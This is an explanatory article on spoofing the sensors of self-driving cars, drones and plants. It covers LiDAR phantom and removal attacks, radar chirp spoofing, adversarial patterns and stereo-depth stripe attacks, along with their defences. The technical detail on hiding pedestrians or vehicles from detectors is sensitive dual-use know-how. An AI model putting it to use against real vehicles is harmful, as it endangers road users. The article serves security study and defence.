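# Spoofed sensors and safety-critical perception: how false data hides danger, and how far redundant sensors prevent it

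## From sensor readings to a judgement of danger

Self-driving cars, drones and automated industrial plants act on what their sensors report. A car brakes because its software finds an obstacle in the data from a camera, laser scanner or radar, and it has no other information about the road. Sensor spoofing means sending a sensor false signals so that it reports fabricated data. This becomes a safety problem when a system relies on a safety classifier, a learned model that maps sensor readings to a judgement of whether the present state is dangerous, such as "obstacle ahead" or "road clear". False readings can make the classifier miss a real hazard. The usual protection is redundancy: several sensors that work on different physics cover the same scene, so that one falsified sensor should not determine the judgement alone. How much protection this gives depends partly on logic and partly on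 how real systems combine their sensors. Most of the experiments concern road vehicles.

### One braking decision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had attacked the car, but the crash is a useful first example because the US National Transportation Safety Board had the car's logs, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the steps between sensors and brakes in unusual detail.

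The car carried one LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined their data to detect objects and classify each as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It also tracked each object by linking successive detections to work out a heading and a speed. A prediction step then extended each track into possible future paths, which depended on the object's class. The software predicted that a vehicle in a travel lane would keep moving with the traffic, but it treated an "other" as stationary, and so as an obstacle only if it lay directly in the car's way. The planner adjusted speed or steering where a predicted path crossed the car's own. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or an abrupt enough change in deceleration, the software declared an emergency and then suppressed braking for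 one second.

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 45 mph and was roughly 110 metres away from her. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her or predicted her path, and every change of class made the prediction step discard the history of where she had been. According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, the system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At 45 mph that leaves about 24 metres, and a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 to stop. By then the sensors had been registering a real person for more than four seconds. (The NTSB named as the probable cause the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. The design relied on her to intervene in such an emergency.)

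The safety classifier in this chain is the detector together with its class labels, and it turns sensor readings into a judgement such as "there is a pedestrian at that spot". It comes after the sensors and before the tracker, the path prediction, the planner and the brakes. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) divide the same chain into perception, planning and control in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. They stress that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct. The planner works from a list of objects, so if the pedestrian is missing from the list, it plans as if no pedestrian were there.

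### What the sensors measure, and how a system combines them

A camera records the light that reaches each pixel, and a neural network can use this flat image to recognise signs, lane markings and types of object. The camera does not measure distance directly and performs poorly in low light. Attackers can also design visual patterns that cause the network to make errors.

LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and times their return. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface is 30 metres away. Each scan produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points with precise depth. Fog, heavy rain and snow degrade the measurements, and the receiver can register an attacker's laser light as an echo.

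Automotive radar sends out radio waves of steadily changing frequency and compares the echo with the outgoing wave to measure an object's distance, angle and speed. It keeps working in fog and rain, but its picture is much coarser than a camera's or a LiDAR's. Forged radio signals can make a false object appear or hide a real one.

Because these weaknesses differ, vehicles combine data from the sensors, a technique called sensor fusion. Early fusion joins raw data or learned features before the system detects any objects. For example, the software might use the known positions of the two sensors to project the LiDAR points onto the camera image, then pass both to a single network. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system then merges the lists of detected objects, for instance by treating a LiDAR box and a camera box as one object when they overlap enough in the image.

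Suppose a pedestrian at dusk leaves a faint outline in the camera image and a thin cluster of LiDAR points. Each sensor's detector is 40 per cent confident but reports only detections above 50 per cent, so late fusion has nothing to merge. An early-fusion network receives the outline and the cluster together and may well detect the pedestrian. However, false points from one sensor also enter the features on which the network bases all its detections. Early fusion also requires precise calibration and more computing power, as Khan and colleagues note. Late fusion is more modular, but an attacker can defeat it by spoofing several sensors independently.

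### Why correct software can miss a real hazard

Let *x* be the state of the world, say a road with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Sensor number *i* returns a reading

*zᵢ* = *hᵢ*(*x*) + *nᵢ*,

where *hᵢ* stands for the physics of that sensor and *nᵢ* for noise. The safety classifier is a function *f*(*z*₁, …, *zₙ*) whose value is either "danger" or "safe". The world *x* is not among its arguments. An attacker who falsifies sensor *i* replaces *zᵢ* with *zᵢ* + *aᵢ*, and *f* computes its answer from the altered reading exactly as its designers intended.

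Suppose the attacker can make the readings from the road with the pedestrian identical to those from an empty road. Then *f* must return the same answer for both, so if it judges the empty road correctly, it misjudges the road with the pedestrian. Retraining and debugging do not help, because the input no longer contains any difference between the two roads. The system can distinguish them only with readings the attacker has not altered, and how many of those it needs depends on its rule for combining readings.

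In a milder case, the readings still differ from those of an empty road, but *f* puts them on the wrong side of its boundary. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term evasion attack for an attacker's modification of a model's input at deployment so that the model misclassifies it, often by a change so small that a person would still recognise the object. A better model could in principle classify these inputs correctly. Better training may therefore be enough when the classifier failed to use information in the readings, but when that information was gone, the remedy is more sensors.

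All of this applies to other machines as well as cars. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers, describes self-driving cars, ground robots and drones as variants of one architecture. A drone depends heavily on accelerometers and gyroscopes to stay stable (the low-level control loops of PX4, a flight controller, run at 400 cycles a second), and sound waves can shake these sensors so that they report motion that has not happened. Many drones also use a downward-facing camera to estimate their drift, and projected light can falsify that estimate. An industrial controller that judges from temperature and pressure whether a reactor is overheating fits the same formula, but its input is a few numbers instead of an image. If false readings match those of a normal reactor, the controller has no basis for shutting it down.

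### Kinds of attack

A hiding attack makes the system miss a real hazard. A phantom attack, which Khan and colleagues call an appearing or creating attack, makes it report a hazard that does not exist. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving software, describe phantom attacks in which a false obstacle or a false red light leaves a car stuck and blocks the traffic behind it. Hard braking at speed can itself cause a crash. But a phantom at least makes the vehicle more cautious, and somebody can investigate why the car stopped for no visible reason. A hiding attack removes the reason to brake and may leave no sign of trouble before the collision, so it is the more serious failure for a safety classifier, which is there to catch hazards. Designers have to trade one risk against the other, because a car that brakes whenever any one sensor reports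 an obstacle is less likely to miss a hidden hazard but easier to stop with a phantom.

Attackers can reach the classifier by different routes. They can send false signals to a sensor, such as forged laser returns, radar echoes or satellite positioning signals. They can place an adversarial object in the scene, meaning a physical object or pattern designed to make a learned model err, such as a stop sign with stickers on it or an oddly shaped object on the road. They can also tamper with data inside the machine, for example by using malware to rewrite readings before they reach the classifier, or by planting a hidden trigger in the training data. Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues catalogued, 63.0 per cent altered the physical surroundings, 27.8 per cent went through the sensors and 11.1 per cent relied on internal access (a few used more than one route). These shares cover research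 up to about 2021 and reflect what researchers chose to study more than what criminals would do.

A false signal makes the reading itself untrue, and a sensor that can recognise its own pulses has some chance of rejecting it. When the attack uses an adversarial object, the camera records the stickers accurately but the network misinterprets the image, so checking the signal's origin reveals nothing wrong. The object is also in view of every sensor at once, whereas a false signal has to suit the physics of the kind of sensor it targets. Tampering inside the machine is a matter for ordinary computer security. Extra sensors offer little protection against an intruder who can rewrite all their outputs in the same place, so redundant sensing should be judged by how well it protects against false signals and adversarial objects.

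### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, which NIST takes to include the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). Assuming this much knowledge tests a system against the worst case, though NIST concedes that the assumption is very strong. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. In a transfer attack, a common black-box method, the attacker builds a deceptive input against their own model and relies on the target to make the same mistake. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture but not of the learned parameters.

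Two thirds of the attacks in the survey by Shen and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, and only 9.3 per cent assumed a black-box one. In the later collection by Khan and colleagues, the black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while those on LiDAR and radar tend to assume inside knowledge. Some of these assumptions are implausible outside a laboratory. For example, Zhang and colleagues point to an attack that uses false satellite positioning signals to distort a car's point cloud. Designing it requires the victim's own LiDAR data, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have. A successful white-box attack therefore shows that a weakness exists, but is much weaker evidence of how likely anyone is to exploit it.

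An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack around it. NIST treats this as a form of white-box attack in which the analyst explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the protective measures. The category exists because researchers have repeatedly published defences that held against weak attackers but later failed against stronger attacks. Only three of the eight papers on driving defences that Shen and colleagues examined had tried any adaptive attack. For sensor fusion, an adaptive attacker knows which sensors the vehicle carries and how it weighs them.

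### What an attack success rate counts

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack reached its stated goal, but they define trials and goals differently. For example, an attack might hide a pedestrian in 90 per cent of frames from a detector that processes ten frames a second. If each frame is a trial, the success rate is 90 per cent. If a trial lasts one second and the attack succeeds only when the detector misses the pedestrian in all ten frames, the rate falls to about 35 per cent (0.9 to the tenth power, on the unrealistic assumption that frames are independent). If success means a collision, the rate cannot be calculated from the per-frame figure alone, because it also depends on speed, distance and how the rest of the vehicle responds to an occasional detection.

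Shen and colleagues found that 90.5 per cent of the works they surveyed measured an attack's effects on a single component, such as the detector, and 25.4 per cent measured its effects on the vehicle's behaviour. To see whether the choice of measure matters, they ran attacks on stop-sign detection in a simulator, under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The detector and whole-vehicle results differed widely and often contradicted each other.

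The target and the test conditions vary too. Attacking a lone LiDAR detector is much easier than attacking a car that also has cameras, yet Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (the estimate of the vehicle's own position) had been evaluated under sensor fusion. Some teams add the attack to recorded datasets, others use driving simulations, and a minority test on physical roads, where light and weather interfere. The detector's own errors also affect the results. If it overlooks one distant pedestrian in five with no attacker present, a success rate of 60 per cent includes some misses that the attacker did not cause.

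A rate of 80 per cent in one study and 60 per cent in another does not show that the first attack is stronger. Shen and colleagues argue that results for whole vehicles are comparable only when the driving scenario and the way of calculating the metric are the same. The safest comparisons come from a single study that tests the same system with and without the attack, or with one sensor and with several.

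## False signals in LiDAR and radar

A LiDAR or radar, unlike a camera, sends out a signal and measures its return. It has no separate evidence that a surface reflected the signal, so if a false signal of the right form arrives at the right moment, the sensor reports an object that is not there. Some false signals can also make it stop detecting a real object.

### Distance from delay

A LiDAR pulse travels to a surface and back at the speed of light, *c*. If the echo arrives after a delay Δ*t*, the distance is

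*d* = *c* Δ*t* / 2,

where the division by two accounts for the return journey. To shift a point by 10 metres, an attacker has to change the delay by 2 × 10 / (3 × 10⁸) seconds, or about 67 nanoseconds. The Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning LiDAR that most researchers in this field have used as their target, listens for about 667 nanoseconds after each pulse, which corresponds to its maximum range of 100 metres. A strong enough infrared pulse that enters the receiver during that time can become a point in the scan.

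A LiDAR sensor calculates the direction of each point from where the laser was aimed when it fired, so the timing of a false pulse sets only the point's distance along that line of sight. To draw a shape, the attacker sends one pulse for each line of sight as the scan sweeps past, each with its own delay.

The earliest attack, from 2015, relayed the LiDAR's own pulses. Because light takes time to reach the attacker's device and return, the false points could not appear closer to the car than the device. To create a nearer point, the attacker must send a false pulse before the real one reaches the device. This is possible if the LiDAR fires on a fixed schedule, because the attacker can detect one pulse and calculate when the next ones will follow. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) call this synchronised spoofing in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, and class it as a white-box attack on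 the sensor because the attacker has to know the scan pattern in advance.

### Adding an obstacle

A handful of false points creates a false obstacle only if a learned detector detects one. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) were the first to study this step closely, in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They tried to make Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, detect an obstacle about 5 metres in front of the car. In the laboratory, they could place around 100 false points in a VLP-16 scan, 60 of them reliably, across a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. They then merged these points into LiDAR data that Baidu had recorded on real roads.

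Injecting false points blindly did not make Apollo report any false obstacles. The team replayed the laser traces unchanged, then moved them to 100 different angles around the car, then tried 100 random patterns of 160 points each at distances of 4 to 6 metres. A real car at that distance fills a much wider angle than the false points did and can return up to a thousand points.

Cao and colleagues therefore optimised the false points against the model. Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and describes the points in each cell by a few features, such as their number and greatest height. For every cell *k* its network then estimates, among other things, the probability *pₖ* that the cell belongs to an obstacle and a confidence *qₖ* in the detection. The attackers could rotate the cluster of false points around the sensor, move it nearer or farther, and stretch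 its height. They searched for the combination that minimised

*L* = Σ (1 − *pₖqₖ*) *mₖ*,

where the weight *mₖ* is largest at the spot where the false obstacle should appear. A lower *L* means that the network is closer to reporting an obstacle there. An ordinary optimiser often got stuck, because *L* is nearly flat over large changes and noisy over small ones, so the team started it from many sampled positions. This raised the average success rate from 18.9 to 43.3 per cent. With 60 false points it reached about 75 per cent.

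Reflections from the road also helped the false points register as an obstacle. In one successful attack, the attackers added only 20 points, but Apollo reported an obstacle made up of 283. Apollo flattens the point cloud onto a grid, which discards some of the height information, and it had merged ground reflections into the obstacle. Part of the weakness was therefore in Apollo's preprocessing, and filtering out ground points would reduce it.

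In Apollo's simulator, the phantom made a car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. But the attacker needed full knowledge of the model, the success rates came from 300 scans in one 30-second recording, and nobody had aimed a laser at a moving car.

Better hardware has since made the optimisation unnecessary on the VLP-16. Sato and colleagues placed more than 6,000 false points across over 80 degrees of a scan. A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so an attacker can now draw the whole car instead of searching for a small pattern that deceives the network. The false points were off by about 10 centimetres within one scan and 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. When the team modelled these capabilities on recorded data, five detectors reported the false car in 80 to 100 per cent of the test scenes. Defences that identify false objects by their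 low number of points do not help against this attack.

### Removing an obstacle

An attacker can hide a real obstacle from LiDAR, though this seems harder than inventing one because the obstacle keeps reflecting light whatever the attacker does. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) presents the Physical Removal Attack, which makes the LiDAR and its software discard those reflections.

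The attack relies on two ordinary features of spinning LiDARs. If one pulse produces several echoes, the sensor by default keeps only the strongest. Because measurements at very short range are unreliable, the sensor and the software that processes its data also delete any point closer than a minimum distance. For the VLP-16, the minimum is 40 centimetres in the sensor and 90 centimetres under Apollo's default settings. These distances correspond to round-trip delays of about 2.7 and 6 nanoseconds.

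Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 metres ahead. The attacker sends a strong false pulse that gives a distance below the minimum. The sensor keeps it and drops the weaker echo from the pedestrian, then the filter deletes the false point for being too close, so the detector receives neither point. If the attacker repeats this for every line of sight that meets the pedestrian, the point cloud has a gap where the person was. Both the false and the real points disappeared even when the team set the sensor to record two echoes per pulse.

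The attacker does not need to know anything about the neural network. Knowing the LiDAR model and the general family of driving software is enough. The false points need no particular shape, but the pulses must match the sensor's firing schedule.

Indoors, with the attacking device 2.5 metres from the sensor, Cao and colleagues could reliably remove every point in a sector 45 degrees wide, or about 3,600 points at roughly 80 per degree. In outdoor tests at up to 10 metres, the sector narrowed with distance and was smaller by day than at night. But an attacker rarely needs 45 degrees. For objects 6 to 28 metres away in KITTI, a public collection of road recordings, 8 degrees completely covered a pedestrian and 24 degrees a vehicle. Detectors failed with even less removed. Apollo stopped detecting pedestrians after the removal of 3 degrees and vehicles after 15, while PointPillars, another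 widely used LiDAR detector, missed them after 2 and 6 degrees.

To test a moving target, the team mounted the LiDAR on a car and drove it at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone, starting 5 metres away, while a camera-guided device beside the cone aimed the laser. The attack removed at least 90 per cent of the cone's points in 92.7 per cent of cases and all of them in 83.6 per cent, where each case is apparently a single scan. The experiment is evidence that a device can follow a moving LiDAR at low speed and short range, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could do the same in traffic, where aiming is much harder.

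In the same study, Cao and colleagues tested whether systems that also used a camera would still detect the objects. They selected 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI that were easy to detect, deleted LiDAR points as the attack would, and left the camera images untouched. They then ran three fusion systems on the altered data: AVOD, which uses early fusion; Frustum-ConvNet, which uses the camera to select a region of the point cloud and searches for the object there; and Autoware, an open-source driving system that uses late fusion.

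Share of obstacles detected, in per cent, by width of the removed sector:

| Fusion system | Pedestrians, no attack | Pedestrians, 4° | Pedestrians, 8° | Vehicles, no attack | Vehicles, 15° | Vehicles, 24° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73 | 4 | 4 | 72 | 8 | 6 |
| AVOD | 80 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 6 | 8 |
| Autoware | 63 | 4 | 0 | 44 | 1 | 0 |

The camera still captured all of these obstacles clearly. But all three systems report objects as three-dimensional boxes and depend on LiDAR points to place them. Autoware also requires the camera and LiDAR detections to overlap by at least half, so without LiDAR points it discards the camera's detections. In these designs the camera improves accuracy in normal operation but cannot replace the LiDAR.

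The scoring somewhat overstates the collapse in detection. A detection counts in the table only if its box closely fits the object's true position. Averaged over looser and stricter requirements, Frustum-ConvNet still detected 29 per cent of vehicles at 24 degrees, compared with 78 per cent without an attack. It must have drawn boxes for a fair number of vehicles in the wrong place or at the wrong size, and a car might still brake for some of those. Autoware also missed more than half of the vehicles even without an attack.

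In a simulator, removing a 5-degree sector of sensor data made Apollo drive into pedestrians and stationary cars at up to 32 km/h. In some runs, the obstacle was in the removed sector for only 40 per cent of the drive, but Apollo still hit it because it reappeared too late for the car to stop. The simulation assumed that every point in the sector vanished.

Retraining a detector cannot restore the missing points, but the attack also erases the ground and the buildings behind the obstacle, which leaves an unnatural gap in the scan. Cao and colleagues proposed a check that raises an alarm whenever a gap is wider than one degree. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 scans from their real attacks, and raised false alarms in about 0.02 per cent of ordinary KITTI scenes. Existing defences that examine shadows and blocked lines of sight failed. The check is fast and needs little computing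 power, but it would miss an attack that leaves false points in the sector instead of a gap.

### What newer LiDARs prevent

To make a false car appear or carry out the Physical Removal Attack, the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire. Many newer LiDARs make this very difficult, although their manufacturers seem to have been trying to stop nearby LiDARs from picking up each other's pulses.

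One remedy is timing randomisation, in which the sensor varies the interval between its pulses. An attacker who misjudges when the sensor will fire by Δ*t* misplaces the false point by *c*Δ*t*/2. The Livox Horizon varies the interval over a range of about 0.3 microseconds, so a false point can land up to 45 metres from its intended position. Other sensors randomise less, and on the RoboSense Helios the typical error is 1.5 metres.

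The other remedy is pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor gives its pulses a recognisable form and ignores echoes that lack it. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses in quick succession for each measurement. Sato and colleagues infer that the spacing between the pulses serves as the fingerprint, though they had no manufacturer documentation to confirm this.

Their study covered nine LiDARs, three of an older generation and six newer ones, and is still the broadest comparison. They measured false points on seven of the sensors, and an attacker could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. Even the related first-generation VLP-32c was protected, by accident, because it fires two lasers at once, so false points come in pairs at equal distance. The Physical Removal Attack did not work on any of the newer sensors. Nearly all earlier research had used the VLP-16, so many of the earlier findings about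 drawing false objects do not apply to current hardware.

An attacker can still send pulses at random and hope that the detector mistakes the scattered points for a car. Sato and colleagues simulated this with the amounts of randomisation they had measured. For five detectors trained on KITTI, the average success rate dropped to between 16 and 34 per cent. But the results varied greatly with the training data. They compared five versions of PointPillars, each trained on a different dataset. The version trained on Apollo's data reported a false car in 10 per cent of cases on average, while the version trained on nuScenes did so every time, regardless of the randomisation. The nuScenes version will report a car from as few as 10 points. The same sensor feature can therefore almost stop an attack on one model and do nothing for another, although the test was lenient in counting any detection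 that touched the target area as a success.

Fingerprinting kept out far more of the false pulses. Only 113 false points appeared on the XT32, about 2 per cent of the points in the affected sector, because two random pulses occasionally had the right spacing. Yet a hundred points may be enough to fake an object if they lie in the right places. Thinning a simulated false car to 100 points lowered the attack's success rate by only 3 per cent on average, and the loss became substantial only at around 10 points. A more complex fingerprint would let fewer false pulses through, but designing one that keeps the laser eye-safe is hard.

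### Removal without prediction

Hiding an object from a LiDAR takes less control than faking one, because the attacker only has to destroy the object's shape and its points can end up anywhere. Sato and colleagues used this in an attack they call high-frequency removal, which sends false pulses more often than the LiDAR sends its own. At least one false pulse then arrives whenever the sensor is detecting echoes, so randomising the timing of the LiDAR's pulses does not help. If the false pulses are *T* seconds apart, the first one arrives at a random moment within *T*, which puts the false point at a random distance between zero and *cT*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. The points that belonged to a pedestrian scatter along their lines of sight and no longer form the shape of a person.

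On the VLP-16, the method removed 78 per cent of the points in the affected sector, compared with 97 per cent for the Physical Removal Attack. Sensors with timing randomisation did no better than older ones. The Livox Horizon lost 80 per cent of its points and the Intel L515 lost 91 per cent. The Helios lost only 25 per cent, but it has an unusually tall field of view, and in the central band that matters for traffic it lost about as much as the others. The Ouster OS1-32 lost 28 points in total, because the team had no laser of the matching wavelength. Fingerprinting was the only design feature that protected a sensor, and the XT32, which uses it, lost 113 points. In a test with real vehicles, the attack hid five cars from the LiDAR.

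Timing randomisation protects much better against phantoms than against hidden hazards. In 2025, researchers presented an adapted removal attack that uses partial knowledge of the sensor's scan timing. It also works against fingerprinting, which had seemed to protect against both phantoms and hidden hazards.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on malware hidden inside LiDAR sensors, describes jamming as easy to detect, because the density of points changes abruptly, and as harmless once the interference stops. Precise spoofing, it adds, is hard to keep up against a moving vehicle because the attacker has to aim, synchronise and transmit continuously. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), which treats high-frequency removal as a form of jamming, argues that existing countermeasures do not prevent failures as serious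 as missing a pedestrian, because the scan becomes nearly random noise from which no software can recover the scene. Both assessments can be right, since a car may well notice that its scan has turned into noise and slow down, but still not know where the pedestrian is. The second paper's proposed remedy is to use the full waveform, the receiver's whole light signal over time, which contains more information than the few echoes the sensor normally extracts.

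False points can also make a car miscalculate its position. Many robots and vehicles locate themselves by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier scans or a map. Attacks on this step used to fail in city streets and indoor spaces, where many real features keep the match stable. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) succeeded in such places by changing the false points over time, so that the matching software registers the change as movement. As a defence, they compare the result with readings from the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and do not respond to laser light. They report that this comparison detects the attack accurately and reduces the resulting position error.

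Attackers can use radio waves as well as light to interfere with a LiDAR. The receiver converts each echo into a small voltage, which the timing circuit then processes. Strong radio waves can induce voltages in the same wiring, and the circuit may then register an echo that never occurred or miss a real one. Optical filters do not block this electromagnetic interference, so the sensor needs electrical shielding.

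### Radar

Most automotive radars work with chirps, radio waves of steadily rising frequency, instead of timing a pulse. An object at distance *d* returns the chirp after 2*d*/*c* seconds, and by then the outgoing frequency has risen. If it rises at a rate *S*, the difference between the two frequencies is

*f* = 2*Sd*/*c*, and therefore *d* = *cf*/(2*S*).

If the radar's frequency rises by 20 megahertz per microsecond and a car is 30 metres away, the echo returns after 200 nanoseconds. In that time, the outgoing frequency rises by 4 megahertz. The radar measures this difference between the outgoing signal and the echo, and uses it to calculate the distance of 30 metres.

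The radar measures speed by repeating the chirp, typically 256 times in one measurement frame. Between two chirps that start a time *T* apart, an object with relative speed *v* moves by *vT*. This is too little to change the measured distance, but it shifts the echo's phase (its position within the wave cycle) by φ = 4π*vT*/λ, where λ is the wavelength, so *v* = φλ/(4π*T*). At 77 gigahertz the wavelength is about 4 millimetres. An object approaching at 10 m/s moves half a millimetre in 50 microseconds, which shortens the round trip by one millimetre and shifts the phase by about a quarter of a cycle.

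To add an object, an attacker imitates the victim's chirps, with a slight delay to set the object's distance and a phase shift to set its speed. The attacker must know the chirp's slope and timing, and most early attacks assumed this knowledge. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) presents a black-box attack that listens to the radar for six frames, estimates these parameters and predicts when the next frames will begin. The estimates have to be precise because, as with LiDAR, a timing error of 20 nanoseconds misplaces the false object by 3 metres. In the evaluation, 90 per cent of false objects appeared within 1.09 metres of the intended distance and 0.12 m/s of the intended speed.

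To hide an object, Hunt and colleagues exploited the way a radar separates objects from noise. A common method reports an object only if a cell in the radar's distance-and-speed map is stronger than the average of its neighbours by a set factor. Say the factor is 4, the background has strength 1 and a car has strength 12. The threshold is then 4, so the radar reports the car. If the attacker raises the background around the car to 5, the threshold rises to 20. The interference also adds 4 to the car's cell, but the total of 16 is below the threshold, so the radar no longer reports the car even though its echo is as strong as before. If the attacker also adds a false object, the car seems to have moved.

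Using simulation and a working prototype, the team found that the attacker could estimate the parameters well enough to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. They tested a single radar and manipulated distance and speed but not direction, so the result does not show how a car with several sensors would react. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) had already reported using deliberately shaped noise to erase physical objects from the output of automotive radars, so the team's claim to be the first to remove real objects needs qualifying. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio-based sensing, lists another system, mmSpoof, that deceived commercial automotive radars from more than 100 metres away.

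Radars' existing methods for dealing with interference from other cars look for occasional bursts in the received signal and blank them out. The interference in *MadRadar* is so similar to the radar's own chirp that it does not stand out as a burst. The attack also worked when the radar used a basic method of randomizing its parameters. Six frames are enough to estimate the parameters, so a radar would probably have to change them more often than that to stop an attacker from estimating them.

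## Objects, patterns and light that mislead cameras and LiDAR

An attacker can also change the scene in front of a sensor instead of forging its signals. The measurements are then genuine, but the software misinterprets them.

### Searching for an adversarial object

To hide a parked car, an attacker needs a surface pattern that pushes the detector's confidence score for the car below the threshold at which it reports an object. Let δ be the pattern, *t* a viewing condition (an angle, a distance and a level of light) and *R*(δ, *t*) the image that a camera would record of the patterned car under that condition. If *s* is the detector's score for the car, the attacker looks for the pattern that minimises

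*J*(δ) = Eₜ[*s*(*R*(δ, *t*))],

where Eₜ is the average over all the conditions the attacker expects. In practice, a computer renders the car under many randomly drawn conditions, averages the scores, changes the pattern slightly to lower the average, and repeats. A white-box attacker can calculate the best change from the network's internals. A black-box attacker tries many candidate patterns, keeps the most successful and draws new candidates that resemble them. The search must also stay within the colours and shapes that a printer can produce.

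The averaging matters because a pattern tuned to one image can depend on details that a small change in position or light removes, such as the exact pixels on which an edge falls. Suppose the detector reports a car when the score is above 0.5, and the car normally scores 0.9. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.1 from one viewpoint but only to 0.8 from nine others, for an average of 0.73. Pattern B lowers it to 0.4 from all ten. Pattern A works better on the one photograph, but an approaching vehicle that passes through all ten viewpoints would still detect the car from nine of them, whereas pattern B would hide it throughout.

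A low average does not guarantee success either. A pattern that scores 0.2 from eight viewpoints and 0.9 from two averages 0.34, which is better than B's average. But the detector would still report the car from those two viewpoints, which may be enough to make the vehicle brake.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attack gains from optimising a sign over several camera images instead of one. In a simulated task, they digitally added signs to camera images to lure a drone onto an unsafe rooftop. Signs fitted to a single image succeeded on 84 per cent of those images but on only 48 per cent of new ones. A sign optimised over several images succeeded on 73 per cent of those images and 71 per cent of new ones.

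Physical tests should cover a range of viewpoints for the same reason. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack that makes a network misread traffic signs under infrared light, which cameras detect but people cannot see. The researchers moved the camera sideways in half-metre steps to imitate different positions in the lane, and the attack's average success rate was above 90 per cent in almost all configurations. It dropped at some positions farther to the side, where the light source's reflection on the sign was more prominent.

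### Stripes and stereo cameras

Some attacks need little or no optimisation because they exploit the way a sensor measures distance. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object appears at different places in the two images. If the lenses are a distance *B* apart, the focal length is *f* pixels and the object shifts by *d* pixels between the images, its depth is

*Z* = *fB*/*d*.

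With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, a car 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels.

To find this shift, the software takes a pixel *x* in the left image, calculates a matching cost *C*(*x*, *d*) for each possible shift *d*, and chooses the shift with the lowest cost. Repeating stripes make that choice ambiguous. If the stripes repeat every *p* pixels, then, as *DepthVanish* (2025) sets out,

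*C*(*x*, *d*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *d* + *np*)

for every whole number *n*. On the car in the example, stripes that repeat every 6 pixels would make shifts of 6, 12 and 18 pixels match about equally well. The corresponding depths are 20, 10 and 6.7 metres. An error of one stripe therefore moves the car 10 metres farther away or 3.3 metres closer.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that an attacker can finely control this error with simple repeating patterns. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras are calibrated and sample a scene in pixels, both of which can affect which match the software chooses. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested the Intel RealSense D435 camera, two widely used matching algorithms (BM and SGBM) and three deep-learning models (PSMNet,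 MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch). The deep-learning models had a similar weakness.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, causing a perception system to underestimate the distance to part of it. In a driving test, half a second of this attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving system. Simulations showed that the attack is feasible at up to 40 km/h. Unnecessary braking is less dangerous than late braking. If an obstacle appears 20 metres too far away, a car at 40 km/h could begin to brake up to 1.8 seconds late.

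Simply repeating a pattern does not always mislead depth estimation. In one test in *DepthVanish*, a network estimated the depth of a simply repeated patch at 7.1 metres, when the true depth was 7. The researchers then optimised the intervals in the pattern. Repetition makes matching ambiguous, but whether a system chooses the wrong match seems to depend on the pattern and the software.

Attackers can also optimise the texture of a whole surface to fool a stereo model. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) presents a camouflage texture that makes an object blend into the background in the estimated depth. The researchers rendered the texture consistently for both lenses and tested it under varying light, weather and viewpoints. It caused a complete driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. However, *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025)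 reports that existing optimised attacks transfer poorly from one stereo architecture to another. Stripes may transfer more easily because every stereo system has to match the two images.

Fences and other regular structures can cause the same errors without an attacker. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed using the similarity scores from the matching step to detect and suppress false depths. Several nearly equal scores would suggest that a repeated pattern has produced more than one possible match.

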